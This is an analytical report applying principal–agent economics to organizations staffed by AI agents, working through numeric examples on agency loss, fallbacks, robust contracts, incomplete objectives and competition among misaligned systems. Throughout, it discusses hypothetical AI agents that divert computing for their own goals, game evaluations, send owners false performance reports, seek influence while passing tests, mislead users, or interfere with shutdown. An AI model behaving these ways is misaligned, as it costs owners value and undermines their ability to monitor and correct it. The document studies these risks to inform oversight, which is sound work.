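# When agency costs in AI-staffed organizations lose their upper limit

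## Agency loss and the fallbacks that limit it

A principal–agent relationship exists whenever one party, the principal, leaves some decisions to another, the agent, who is supposed to act on the principal's behalf. Shareholders and managers have this relationship, as do clients and their lawyers. Agents rarely do exactly what the principal would want, so the principal loses something by delegating. In ordinary companies that loss is limited, because an owner can dismiss the manager, do without one, or sell the company. It is far from obvious that this limit holds in an organization staffed by AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision), especially if those agents are more capable than the owner.

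Lawyers and economists already describe AI systems in these terms. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats the alignment problem, getting an AI system to do what people actually want, as a principal–agent problem with the familiar costs. He adds that a principal cannot tighten control very far without losing the benefit of delegating. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that OpenAI has divided AI development into five stages. The third is agents that work for several days on a user's behalf, and the fifth is systems that function as entire organizations.

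### Jensen and Meckling's three costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard account of agency costs, defining them as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to keep the agent in line, including through audits, budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee its own good behaviour, for instance by paying for an outside audit or accepting a contract that narrows its powers. Residual loss is the money the principal still loses, after worthwhile amounts of monitoring and bonding, because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for the principal.

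Their main example is a manager who owns all of a firm and then sells part of it. As sole owner, he spends the firm's money on perquisites (a grander office, a bigger computer than the work needs, supplies bought from friends) until the last dollar spent gives him a dollar's worth of enjoyment. Once he has sold 5 percent of the shares, a dollar of perquisites costs him only 95 cents, so he takes more of them.

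Suppose the firm is worth $10 million before the sale and the manager's extra perquisites will cost it $200,000. Buyers who expect this pay $490,000 for 5 percent of the firm, which is 5 percent of $9.8 million. The manager's remaining shares are worth $9.31 million, so he ends up with $9.8 million in all and bears the whole $200,000 fall in the firm's value, which is the residual loss. But each extra dollar of perquisites was worth between 95 cents and a dollar to him, so his own net loss is less than $10,000.

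The manager bears the loss, so he has reason to reduce it. Jensen and Meckling show that he will agree to monitoring that saves more than it costs him, including the perquisites he gives up, because buyers then pay more for the shares. It also makes no difference who pays the auditor if the audit is equally effective whoever commissions it.

All of this depends on the buyers' forecast. Jensen and Meckling assume that the market estimates the manager's future behaviour without bias. Buyers who expected no change in that behaviour would pay $500,000 for shares worth $490,000 and bear part of the loss. An owner who installs AI agents is in much the same position, protected only to the extent that the forecast of the agents' behaviour is right.

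Jensen and Meckling suspect that the most important conflict arises because a manager with a smaller stake puts less effort into finding profitable new ventures. This may be a bigger problem than perquisites, and the accounts don't show it because they don't record ventures that nobody looked for.

They also warn against treating any agency cost as proof of waste. An arrangement should be compared with the available alternatives, which do not include perfect obedience at no cost. An owner who loses something to AI agents may still be much better off than with no agents.

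### Loss, rent and harm to outsiders

The owner's loss differs from the agent's gain. The agent's gain, which economists call the agency rent, is whatever it receives beyond the least it would have accepted for the job. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a small example of how far the two can diverge. A worker in a gold mine either works hard or shirks, and the mine's owner sees only the gold. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. The chance of a good find is two-thirds if the worker works hard and one-third if the worker shirks. On a fixed wage the worker shirks, so the owner pays nothing and expects $1,000. The smallest bonus that makes hard work worthwhile for the worker is $100 for a good find, and it raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

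We can calculate the rent from these figures. Working hard raises the worker's chance of the bonus by about 33 percentage points, so if a $100 bonus is just enough to make the worker work hard, the effort must cost the worker about $33 (assuming the worker cares only about average pay). An owner who could see the effort would pay $33 and keep $1,467.

- On the fixed wage, the owner falls $467 short of that ideal, and the worker's rent is zero.
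- With the bonus, the owner falls $33 short, and the worker's rent is $33.

The agent's rent rose while the owner's loss fell, so evidence that AI agents earn little for themselves would be almost no help in estimating how much their owner is losing.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) reports the agent's rent (its payment minus its own cost) separately from what the principal spends on inspection. In its experiments, the rent generally fell as the tests became more informative, but the principal had to weigh that saving against the cost of inspecting.

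Outsiders can also lose, and their losses are not included in the owner's loss or the agent's rent. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as scoring well on an evaluation without doing the intended work. More diversion across the economy raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. Each investor takes that probability as given when deciding how much AI capacity to install, and so ignores the harm that decision does to others.

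### Loss without a conflict of interest

An AI agent can cause a loss by pursuing an objective that somebody wrote down incompletely, even if it wants nothing of its own, unlike the shirking miner, who wants something the owner does not. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with contract law, arguing that designers routinely cannot specify a perfect reward for an AI system for reasons similar to why people routinely cannot write contracts that cover every case.

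*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are scarce, so more of one attribute means less of another. If the agent's optimization converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could trade some of it away for more of an attribute the objective includes.

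One of their illustrations is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. A resource constraint keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The best outcome puts each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can fall to zero, the two that count rise to about 7.1 each and the total drops to about 14.1.

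That loss stops at about 6 because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers the case where they can. It assumes, roughly, that no attribute can go to infinity while the principal's utility stays above a given level. Optimization then eventually pushes the principal's utility below any level, however bad, provided a neglected attribute can fall far enough. The "arbitrarily" large loss in their result therefore depends as much on the lack of a lower limit on attributes as on a bad objective. They also show that a principal who can revise the objective along the way may end up better off.

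*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion for very capable agents. Under the paper's conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is good enough at pursuing it, while random or simple behaviour stays harmless. In the paper's example, a power company puts a coding agent in charge of its grid software. The baseline is the value of running the grid as people do today, without the agent, and a catastrophe is any result below a threshold set at or below that baseline. The baseline is close to what an owner could go back to, but the result can fall below it because nobody in the model steps in after the agent has chosen what to do.

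Researchers differ on how much conflict of interest to expect between an AI agent and its principal. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe delegation to an AI agent as a principal–agent problem without divergent interests, in which the residual loss comes from gaps in specification and information and from actions the principal cannot see. Rauba and colleagues think conflict is part of the problem, and point to experiments in which language models pursued covert goals. Who is right affects the remedy but not the size of the loss, because a perfectly loyal replacement with the same incomplete instructions could do the same damage.

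### The running example and its rule

In this example, a firm staffed by AI agents would be worth 100 to its owner if the agents did exactly what the owner wants. All figures are in millions of dollars of present value, which is what future profits are worth today. The 100 is the firm's faithful value. The agency loss is the difference between the faithful value and what the owner gets after paying for monitoring.

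A fallback is what the owner can still get by acting against the agents. Replacing them with faithful ones would restore the 100 but cost 10, leaving 90. Running the firm without AI agents, which this report calls exit, would leave 60. Selling the assets would bring in 25. If these all fail, shareholders can walk away with 0, because limited liability shields them from the company's debts.

The owner's option to switch to a fallback limits the loss. Suppose faithful agents would deliver 100 and the best fallback is worth 90. The owner switches if the agents deliver less than 90 and keeps them otherwise, so the owner gets at least 90 and loses at most 10. In general, the limit on the loss is the faithful value minus the value of the best fallback.

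| Fallbacks still open | Best fallback | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, exit, asset sale | 90 | 10 |
| Exit, asset sale | 60 | 40 |
| Asset sale | 25 | 75 |
| None, apart from limited liability | 0 | 100 |

This reasoning extends Jensen and Meckling's. They tie the size of the divergence to the cost of replacing the manager, and add that owners can always sell the firm, whole or in pieces. Selling it whole helps when the buyer can control the managers better or manage the firm in person. If the AI agents come with the firm and no buyer can control them any better, selling it whole does not help, so the example includes only what the assets would fetch separately.

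The limit on agency loss depends only on the owner's best available fallback. If the cost of replacing the agents rose from 10 to 45, replacement would leave the owner with 55. The owner would then prefer exit, which leaves 60, and the limit would rise to 40. An owner with a good replacement available loses nothing today if selling the assets becomes impossible, and so may not notice the change. The limit does not predict the actual loss. Agents may deliver 99, or 91 for years, and the owner would not gain by replacing them in either case.

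Competition between firms may reduce agency loss, but it sets no upper limit on it. Jensen and Meckling point out that a firm with agency costs survives if its competitors' costs are as high, which seems likely where they all use similar AI agents. Pinter finds that price changes discourage some diversion. When agents divert capacity, firms want less labour and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable and further diversion less attractive. But this works only because the agents in the model care about profit as well as their own score, and the effect weakens as the risk of a common loss rises.

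The floor at zero protects only shareholders. As Jensen and Meckling put it, limited liability "does not eliminate the basic risk, it merely shifts it". If the firm owes 150 that it cannot pay, the loss falls on its creditors or the people it injured. Lenders charge more interest if they anticipate this loss, but bystanders have no such opportunity. An owner without limited liability, such as a partner in an ordinary partnership, can end below zero.

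These limits hold only if the owner learns of the loss. Suppose ideal agents would deliver 100 and the fallback would deliver 90, which should limit the loss to 10. If the agents deliver 50 but report 95, the owner keeps them because 95 is more than 90, and loses 50.

The owner must also be able to act in time, because a fallback is worth only what it brings when the owner can use it. If 30 has left the firm for good by the time the owner finds out, a faithful replacement can produce only 70, less the 10 for switching, and the loss is 40. Pinter's owners have this problem because they keep formal authority over the agents but cannot reverse an allocation that the agents have already carried out. Kolt traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to interrupt.

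### Three meanings of "without bound"

A warning that agency costs could grow without bound may mean several things. The mildest is that the loss grows in proportion to the organization. If the firm in the example and its fallbacks became ten times as large, the limit on the loss would rise from $10 million to $100 million, and further growth could raise it past any dollar figure. The owner would still keep at least 90 percent of the faithful value.

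The loss can reach the whole value of the firm, as in the last row of the table, only if every fallback fails or the owner finds out too late or not at all.

The most serious claim is that the damage exceeds the firm's value because outsiders are harmed too. A firm worth $100 million can do $250 million of damage, and the owner's accounts set no upper limit on that harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is relevant to this wider harm, since a shareholder who could lose only the firm would lose nothing more once it was worthless. Economists and AI researchers dispute whether more capable agents increase losses at all.

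The first check is that dispute, because it determines how much one can borrow from the theory of ordinary firms. The next is whether a new agent would have a different disposition (a stable tendency to choose in certain ways, whatever its instructions), and how much switching would cost after entrenchment, when the organization has been built around the old agent. The two conditions follow, and they depend on who produces the performance figures and how far an agent can steer even an owner who reasons well. The checks after that cover the value of exit, the evidence on how much insiders take when owners cannot stop them, and the protection available from debt, mandatory payouts and control over computing power, legal standing and physical assets. Harm to outsiders should be counted separately. The last check is to assume that several limits fail at the same time, since a single cause, such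 as false reports, can disable more than one of them.

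## What theory says when the agent is far more capable than the owner

Much of the argument over whether more capable agents cause bigger losses has taken place in essays and online replies, starting with two pieces from 2019. Formal models from economics and computer science are also relevant, though only some were written with AI in mind.

### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's objection

*What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes how people could lose control of AI systems without a surprise attack by any one of them. One cause is that machine learning works best on goals that somebody can score quickly, so it will raise reported profit more easily than it will serve customers well. Investors may end up owning shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is achieving something.

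The other part concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries out many behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake has good reason to score well, because people use high-scoring systems more. Tests for good behaviour may therefore fail to distinguish it from a loyal system, unless the testers understand more than it does.

At first, an influence-seeking system gains most by being useful. Its incentives change once people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together. He does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that training would do so by default.

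The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that Christiano's scenario does not fit what economists have learned about agents. He expects agency losses to grow roughly in line with the activity, so if AI agents double what an organization does, the owner loses about twice as much to them and still comes out ahead. The scenario requires losses to outgrow the benefits until people are worse off than before, and Hanson knows of no support for that in the literature. Rents and losses are typically modest in economic models of agency, even though these models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which he takes to mean infinitely smart ones.

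Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that the child does worse on average by picking more capable agents. He says the burden of argument is on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

Hanson's evidence is weaker than it sounds because models that assume perfectly rational agents, and usually a perfectly rational principal, cannot show what happens when the agent becomes much cleverer than the principal. Hanson also lists conditions that make agency problems harder, including hidden actions and agents who coordinate easily. Both seem likely in an organization run by copies of one AI model, so someone could accept his whole list and still expect unusually serious agency problems there.

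### Enforcement, rents and what comes after

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, answered with historical examples of child rulers. Richard III was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England but deposed him instead. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists study settings in which courts or rivals punish an agent who goes too far. Without such punishment, he thinks, most of the literature Hanson relies on becomes irrelevant.

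The examples are less convincing than the objection. Advisers have also deposed many adult rulers, so the useful figure would be how much more often they depose child rulers, which nobody in the exchange had.

Another reply to Armstrong was that people will control AI agents by giving them motives in training, not through legal contracts, so a court will have nothing to enforce. That seems right, but the difficulty is then whether the developers gave the agent the motives they intended. Some also expected people to stop using AI agents once contracts with them proved unenforceable. But an owner can stop using them only after noticing the breach, and only if the organization can still run without them.

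In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature and consulted several contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists who model a gap in rationality usually make the principal a sophisticated firm and the agent a consumer who makes mistakes.

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents, and he said it did not. AI systems could earn ordinary rents for years, then use the influence those rents had bought to do the damage. An employee who buys a gun with ordinary wages and shoots the employer has collected no unusual rent. Small rents can also add up. In the running example, an agent that kept 3 a year and earned 7 percent on it would have 100, the value of the whole firm, after about 18 years, if it could own property.

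They were less hopeful about modelling accidents, where the agent does something harmful that the principal never thought of. Most models give the principal a complete list of the agent's possible actions. A modeller can leave a catastrophic action off the list, but then the catastrophe follows directly from the omission, and the economists they spoke to thought such models offered little insight.

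Hanson disagreed. He had claimed only that the burden of argument lay on the other side, and he said any theory can be accused of resting on unproven assumptions. Real principals overlook things all the time, he argued, so if that caused large losses, economists would have had good reason to model it. He added that a model whose conclusions follow quickly can still be useful, as supply and demand shows. Carlier and Davidson granted that the accident scenario needs a principal who overlooks far more than people ordinarily do, and that this counts somewhat against it, but they thought a sudden, very large gap in intelligence could make a principal overlook that much.

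### Carroll's guarantee

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) models an owner who sees an agent's output but not its actions. The owner knows some of the actions the agent could take, but not the others, and judges each contract by its worst possible result.

Suppose the owner pays the agent a share s of output and knows of one action that would produce expected output y₀ and cost the agent c₀. The argument has three steps.

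1. The known action would leave the agent with s·y₀ − c₀.
2. The agent will choose a different action, with output y and cost c, only if it does at least as well: s·y − c ≥ s·y₀ − c₀.
3. Actions cost the agent nothing or more, so s·y ≥ s·y₀ − c₀. Dividing by s gives y ≥ y₀ − c₀/s.

Take y₀ = 100, c₀ = 9 and s = 0.3. The known action earns the agent 30 and costs it 9, leaving 21. An effortless action that produced 70 would also leave it with 21, and it would turn down any effortless action that produced less. Expected output is therefore at least 70, and the owner, who keeps 70 percent of output, gets at least 49.

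Carroll shows that the best share is √(c₀/y₀), which is 30 percent here. At 20 percent the agent is easier to tempt away from the known action, and the owner's guarantee falls to 44. At 50 percent the owner gives away too much, and the guarantee is only 41. Carroll proves that no other single contract, however elaborate, guarantees more than the best simple share. Offering the agent a menu of contracts does not raise the guarantee either, though choosing between contracts at random should.

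The formula does not include the agent's intelligence. Carroll gets the same worst case whether the agent has one unknown option or a million, which is good support for Hanson. This result also suggests that models of principals who overlook things can be informative, although Carroll's owner knows that the list of the agent's options may be incomplete and chooses a contract with that in mind.

Still, 49 is well below the 91 an owner could keep by watching the agent and paying only its costs. The guarantee also depends on the one action the owner knows about, so an agent capable of producing 1,000 might deliver 70 without violating it.

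### How the guarantee fails

Step 3 assumes that the agent gains nothing from misbehaving except saved effort. Suppose instead that some actions also bring it a private benefit worth up to b, such as using the firm's computers for its own project. The lowest possible cost is then −b instead of zero, and the same steps give y ≥ y₀ − (c₀ + b)/s.

With a 30 percent share, the guarantee falls to zero when b reaches 21, which equals the agent's net gain from honest work. The owner can keep the guarantee above zero at higher values of b by paying the agent more, as these figures from Carroll's formulas show.

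| Largest private benefit (b) | Owner keeps at least, paying 30% | Best share to pay | Owner keeps at least, paying the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 30% | 49 |
| 7 | 33 | 40% | 36 |
| 16 | 12 | 50% | 25 |
| 40 | 0 | 70% | 9 |
| 91 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Carroll says the model does not suit cases where the agent might steal all the output. A more capable agent would probably find more uses for the firm's money and computing power, so capability is most likely to raise the owner's loss through b.

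A second assumption is that output never falls below zero. Suppose the agent finds a gamble that costs it nothing, brings in 100 with probability 0.7 and destroys 300 with probability 0.3. If the agent receives 30 percent of any gain and bears none of any loss, it expects to earn 21, as much as from honest work, while the owner expects to lose 41.

Carroll's remedy is to pay the agent a share of everything above the worst possible output. If the worst is −300, the best contract pays 15 percent of the sum of output and 300, and expected output cannot drop below 40. But the agent's expected pay is then at least 51, so the owner could expect to lose as much as 11, and hiring nobody would be safer. The owner's guaranteed minimum keeps falling as the possible damage grows.

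The owner must also measure true output, because an agent that can fake the figures can earn its share without producing anything.

Finally, incentive pay works only if the agent values it. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that such pay "has no purchase" on an AI agent. Carlier and Davidson thought this mattered little, since computing power could replace a wage. But the owner cannot easily tell how much the agent values the reward. If the agent valued it at a tenth of what the owner intended, a 30 percent share would motivate it only as much as a 3 percent share should, and the guarantee in the example would no longer hold.

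Pinter takes a middle position, since his AI agents care about profit as well as their own score, perhaps because revenue pays for their computing. Each additional unit of capacity an agent diverts raises its score by less, so the agent stops when the next unit is worth as much to it in production. To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers implied fairly little diversion, and their pessimistic ones much larger losses. AI models' guesses about AI misbehaviour don't deserve much weight, but the exercise shows how strongly the result depends on the agent's preferences.

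### What happens when the agent only has an objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave pay out of their model because their agent optimizes an incomplete objective. They find that the attributes omitted from the objective end at their minimum. This result assumes that the principal always prefers more of each attribute, that more of any attribute uses up limited resources, and that the objective rises with every attribute it includes.

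An omitted attribute's minimum may be tolerable. In their main theorem, utility eventually drops below any level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of achievable states at least that good is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If the condition fails, the agent can pursue some incomplete objective without this result.

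A small example shows what the condition does. Suppose a principal tells an agent to maximize x, one of two goods, x and y, whose sum cannot exceed 10. If the principal's utility is x + y, the agent can keep trading y for x forever and utility stays at 10. Now suppose instead that each further unit of shortage does more harm than the last, with utility equal to −e^(−x) − e^(−y). When x and y are both 5, utility is about −0.01.

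| Lowest value y can reach | Principal's utility after optimization |
|---|---|
| 0 | about −1 |
| −5 | about −148 |
| −10 | about −22,000 |

The principal's loss depends on whether more of one good can make up for less of another, and on how far the neglected good can fall. A more capable agent can probably make that good fall further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose remedies, one of which is to make the agent leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain for the principal, but someone has to build an agent that avoids changing a long and partly unknown list of attributes.

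The other option is to let the principal revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the agent off. If the agent might destroy things for a trivial gain, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately and get nothing. This approach therefore requires the assumption that the agent never wastes resources and sacrifices one attribute only to raise another that counts. The principal can then name the attributes that currently matter most and be sure of an improvement, as long as the world has not changed much by the next review.

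This limits how fast the agent may act. If an objective is safe for 10 units of change and the principal reviews it every five days, the agent may make at most 2 units of change a day. An agent ten times as fast needs a review every half day. The principal also has to see the state of the world correctly, and the agent must not interfere with the switch. Combining both remedies would in theory lead to the best achievable outcome, but all of these assumptions have to hold at once.

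Marklund and colleagues are more pessimistic about getting the objective right. They measure, in bits, how much information an objective contains about the designer's true preferences, and argue that a safe objective for a very capable agent would need an impractically large number. The argument also applies to human ratings and written principles, because the designer must still supply the information. They propose limiting the agent's capability instead, and prove that the right limit both avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable. In their model, unlike Carroll's, a more capable agent is worse for the principal, because nothing ties what the agent wants to what the principal gets.

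### When delegating to a misaligned agent still pays

An owner may reasonably accept some misalignment in exchange for competence, as people do with financial advisers who charge high fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this makes sense, and distinguishes delegating one kind of decision from delegating all decisions. Delegating all decisions makes sense only if the owner expects to agree with the agent's preferences after learning what it believes and wants, which amounts to near-perfect alignment. An owner who lets AI agents run an entire organization comes close to needing that degree of alignment.

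For a limited set of decisions, the test is much easier and comes down to expected value. In one of their examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice must decide whether to open it. If she decides alone, she always opens it, and her expected payoff is 2. Bob can learn one value that the box does not contain. If he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her expected payoff to about 2.33. But Bob overvalues every payoff by 4 or undervalues it by 3, with equal probability, which reduces her expected payoff to about 1.92. Alice should decide for herself, because Bob's misalignment lowers her expected payoff by 0.42, more than the 0.33 his information adds.

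In another example, a box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Alice would leave it shut if she decided alone. Bob again has extra information but weighs payoffs by their square roots. If he decides, she gains about 23 on average. Herrmann and colleagues let Bob charge 50 and still advise Alice to delegate, because they credit him for the losses he avoids. In money terms, the fee is more than she gains. Their general point still holds, but Alice should pay Bob less than about 23.

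An agent's reach, meaning the range of problems it can take on, also affects the payoff. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, the average payoff is 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob. Greater reach can also do harm, because an AI agent may get into high-stakes situations that its owner would never have faced.

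All of this requires the owner to have sensible beliefs about the agent, and people may not have them. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who can either let an AI system decide or spend attention investigating the problem themselves. On hard problems, the system may do much better than the person despite its bias. The person chooses sensibly given a mistaken belief about what the system will do, so they may delegate when they shouldn't or fail to delegate when they should. This fills a small part of the gap that Carlier and Davidson found.

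*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) examines what to do when an AI system might be a friend or an outright enemy. In its example, a medical treatment helps 40 percent of patients. Treating a patient who needs it has a payoff of 1, and treating one who does not has a payoff of −1. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody, which yields 0. The system is then given a patient attribute that splits people into groups of 40 and 60 percent.

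- A friendly system may find that the smaller group is exactly the group that needs treatment, for a payoff of 0.4 per person.
- A hostile one can report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment when none do. The report agrees with the known 40 percent average, so the doctors cannot catch the lie, and the payoff is −0.6.

Sharing the attribute is better than sharing nothing only if the designer gives the good case more than 60 percent of the weight. A more cautious designer can limit how many patients the system affects. If 25 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 1 percent of all patients, even a hostile system can cause at most 1 percent to be mistreated. This limit holds however clever the system is, but it depends on prior knowledge, because if half of all patients need treatment, the same attribute lets the system mislead doctors about the other 99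 percent. The limit also assumes that the system can influence decisions only through its report.

### The assumptions that decide the size of the loss

Hanson is right that intelligence alone does not make an agent ruinous, and Carroll's result is better evidence for this than the general record of modest rents. But Carroll's guarantee holds only if the agent wants something the owner controls more than anything it could gain by misbehaving, the output figures are true, and the possible damage is limited. Armstrong's worry about enforcement is relevant because an agent that nobody can punish or stop may have a much larger b.

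If rewards do not influence the agent, the owner must restrict what it can access, or revise its instructions and switch it off before too much has changed. If those measures also fail, nothing in these models keeps the loss small.

None of these models can determine how large b is for a particular AI system. That depends on the system's disposition, and an owner who finds b too large will want to know whether it would be different for another system.

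## Checking whether a replacement agent would behave differently

The running example values replacement at 90 because it assumes that the replacements would be faithful. Real replacements may have the same faults as the agents before them. An owner who relies on dismissal therefore needs to know whether the threat affects the current agents and whether their replacements would behave better.

### Why the threat of dismissal works

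Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, model workers who dislike effort and firms that cannot always see it. A worker who shirks saves the cost of the effort, e, each year. The firm catches shirkers at an average rate of q per year and fires them. If V_E is what the job is worth to a shirker, counting all future pay, and V_U is what unemployment is worth, the worker will make the effort only if

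q(V_E − V_U) ≥ e.

The left side is the yearly risk of losing the job multiplied by what the worker would lose with it. If effort costs 10 a year and a shirker lasts two years on average before the firm notices, the job must be worth at least 20 more than unemployment. If a shirker lasts ten years, the job must be worth at least 100 more.

A firm can create this gap by paying more than the going wage. Once every firm does so, no job pays better than another, but firms hire fewer people at the higher wage, and workers' prospect of unemployment deters them from shirking. If a fired worker could immediately find an equally good job, V_E would equal V_U and everyone would shirk.

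The threat of replacement only works on an AI agent that minds being replaced, and the agent may not mind. A model that one firm dismisses also keeps running at every other firm that uses it, much like a worker under full employment, who can quickly find another job. The developer has more at stake because it loses a customer, so the threat may work through the developer, if the developer can find the fault and train it away.

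Shapiro and Stiglitz also discuss reputation and performance bonds. The workers in their model are all identical, so being fired carries no stigma, but they accept that real workers care about their records. Reputation could work well for AI, since a fault in one copy of a model is evidence about every other copy. A bond is money that the worker forfeits if caught shirking. Workers may not have the money, and the firm has a reason to accuse them falsely so it can keep the bond. A developer could afford a bond, but false accusations would still be a problem unless an outsider could check them.

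The replacement must also serve the owner better. The firms in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model can fire a shirker without getting a better worker, because hiring costs them nothing and the new worker responds to the same threat of dismissal. But an owner who must pay 10 to switch AI agents gains only if the new ones deliver more than 10 in additional value. If they would deliver less, capable agents could work this out and would have little reason to fear being replaced.

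### When every substitute has the same faults

Suppose the replacement agent would also cause a loss, d. Replacement then leaves the owner with 90 − d, and the limit on the current agent's loss is 10 + d until d is large enough that exit is the better fallback.

| Loss under the substitute (d) | Value after replacement | Best fallback | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | Replacement | 10 |
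| 10 | 80 | Replacement | 20 |
| 25 | 65 | Replacement | 35 |
| More than 30 | Less than 60 | Exit | 40 |

If every replacement agent loses as much as the incumbent, the owner gains nothing by switching. An owner whose agents deliver 70 would end up with 60 after spending 10 on replacements that also deliver 70. The owner does better to keep the incumbent until it delivers less than 60 and then exit, so the limit on agency costs rises from 10 to 40. Having more vendors to choose from doesn't protect the owner if all their agents lose the same amount.

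### Competition between differently misaligned systems

An owner can benefit from having several substitute agents even if none of them is faithful. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can do nearly as well with several misaligned AI systems as with a perfectly aligned one, if the systems are misaligned in different ways.

In the model, a user must choose an action without knowing the state of the world, and each AI system has useful information about it. Every provider first commits to a rule for how its system will converse, much as a developer fixes a model's weights before release. The user knows these rules and chooses the best response to them. Providers care what the user does, even if the user takes another provider's advice.

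The main condition concerns utility functions, which score each combination of action and state from 0 to 1. It requires a set of non-negative weights, adding up to 1, for which

| w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k + c − u | ≤ ε

for every action and every state. Here u is the user's utility, U₁ to U_k are those of the k systems, and c is a constant, which makes no difference to anyone's choices. In words, some weighted mix of the systems' preferences must match the user's to within ε. No single system has to come close.

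In the version most like hiring, the user evaluates all the systems and then works with the best one. Collina and colleagues show that in every equilibrium (where no provider can gain by changing only its own rule), the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system.

1. Suppose the user gets less than that. Any provider could then switch to the rule a perfectly aligned provider would use, and the user would choose its system.
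2. Since this is an equilibrium, no provider gains by doing so. Each one likes the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one.
3. The weighted mix of their utilities must therefore be at least as high in the present outcome.
4. The mix differs from the user's utility by at most ε in each outcome, apart from the constant, so the user can be at most 2ε worse off now. This contradicts the first step.

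The same guarantee holds when the user consults all the systems, provided that an aligned one could have taught the user the best action. A third version covers a less calculating user, who reports beliefs honestly and usually picks the better action. This user also does nearly as well as possible under a further condition on how the two sides' information overlaps, but the guarantee has extra error terms.

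Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system aims for good patient outcomes but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Suppose there are three companies, each drug has one manufacturer, and each system adds 0.3 to the score of its sponsor's drugs. Averaging the three systems adds 0.1 to every drug's score, which changes no decision, so ε is zero and the doctor does as well as with an unbiased system. If one company leaves the market, the best mix of the remaining two systems adds 0.15 to their sponsors' drugs and nothing to the missing company's. The constant in the condition can halve that error, so ε is 0.075 and the doctor may lose up to 0.15.

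### What a shared disposition does to the guarantee

Now suppose that all three systems instead add 0.3 to any treatment that needs continued monitoring by AI. The best constant brings ε down to 0.15, and the guarantee becomes the aligned result minus 0.3. Every weighted mix of the systems adds the same 0.3, so a doctor with only one of them would have the same guarantee. Competition can cancel biases that differ between systems, but the user is still exposed to any bias they all have.

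If a score of 1 corresponds to the 100 in the running example, the owner could lose 30 to a shared bias of 0.3, whichever system they pick. With the switching cost of 10 added, replacement would then be no better than exit.

Collina and colleagues give one reason to expect the condition to hold. If developers all aim for the user's preferences and miss at random, their errors should average out. They prove that k systems are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

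k > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / (2ε²).

With 10 actions, 10 states, an ε of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 415 systems. Fewer may be enough, since the proof uses a simple average and better weights could reduce the number needed. The larger problem is that the formula holds only if the errors are independent and average to zero. If training biases every system in the same direction, adding systems only makes the average a more precise estimate of the wrong preferences.

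Their experiments support mixing more than they support independence. In one, a language model with a prompt about common-sense morality stood in for the human and scored 1,000 ethical scenarios. The same model then scored them again under 100 reworded prompts, which represented imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted mix had about 52 percent less average squared error than the best single system. On film ratings, where the target was the average rating from real people, the reduction was about 71 percent. The weights matter, because on the films an unweighted average of the systems did worse than the best single system.

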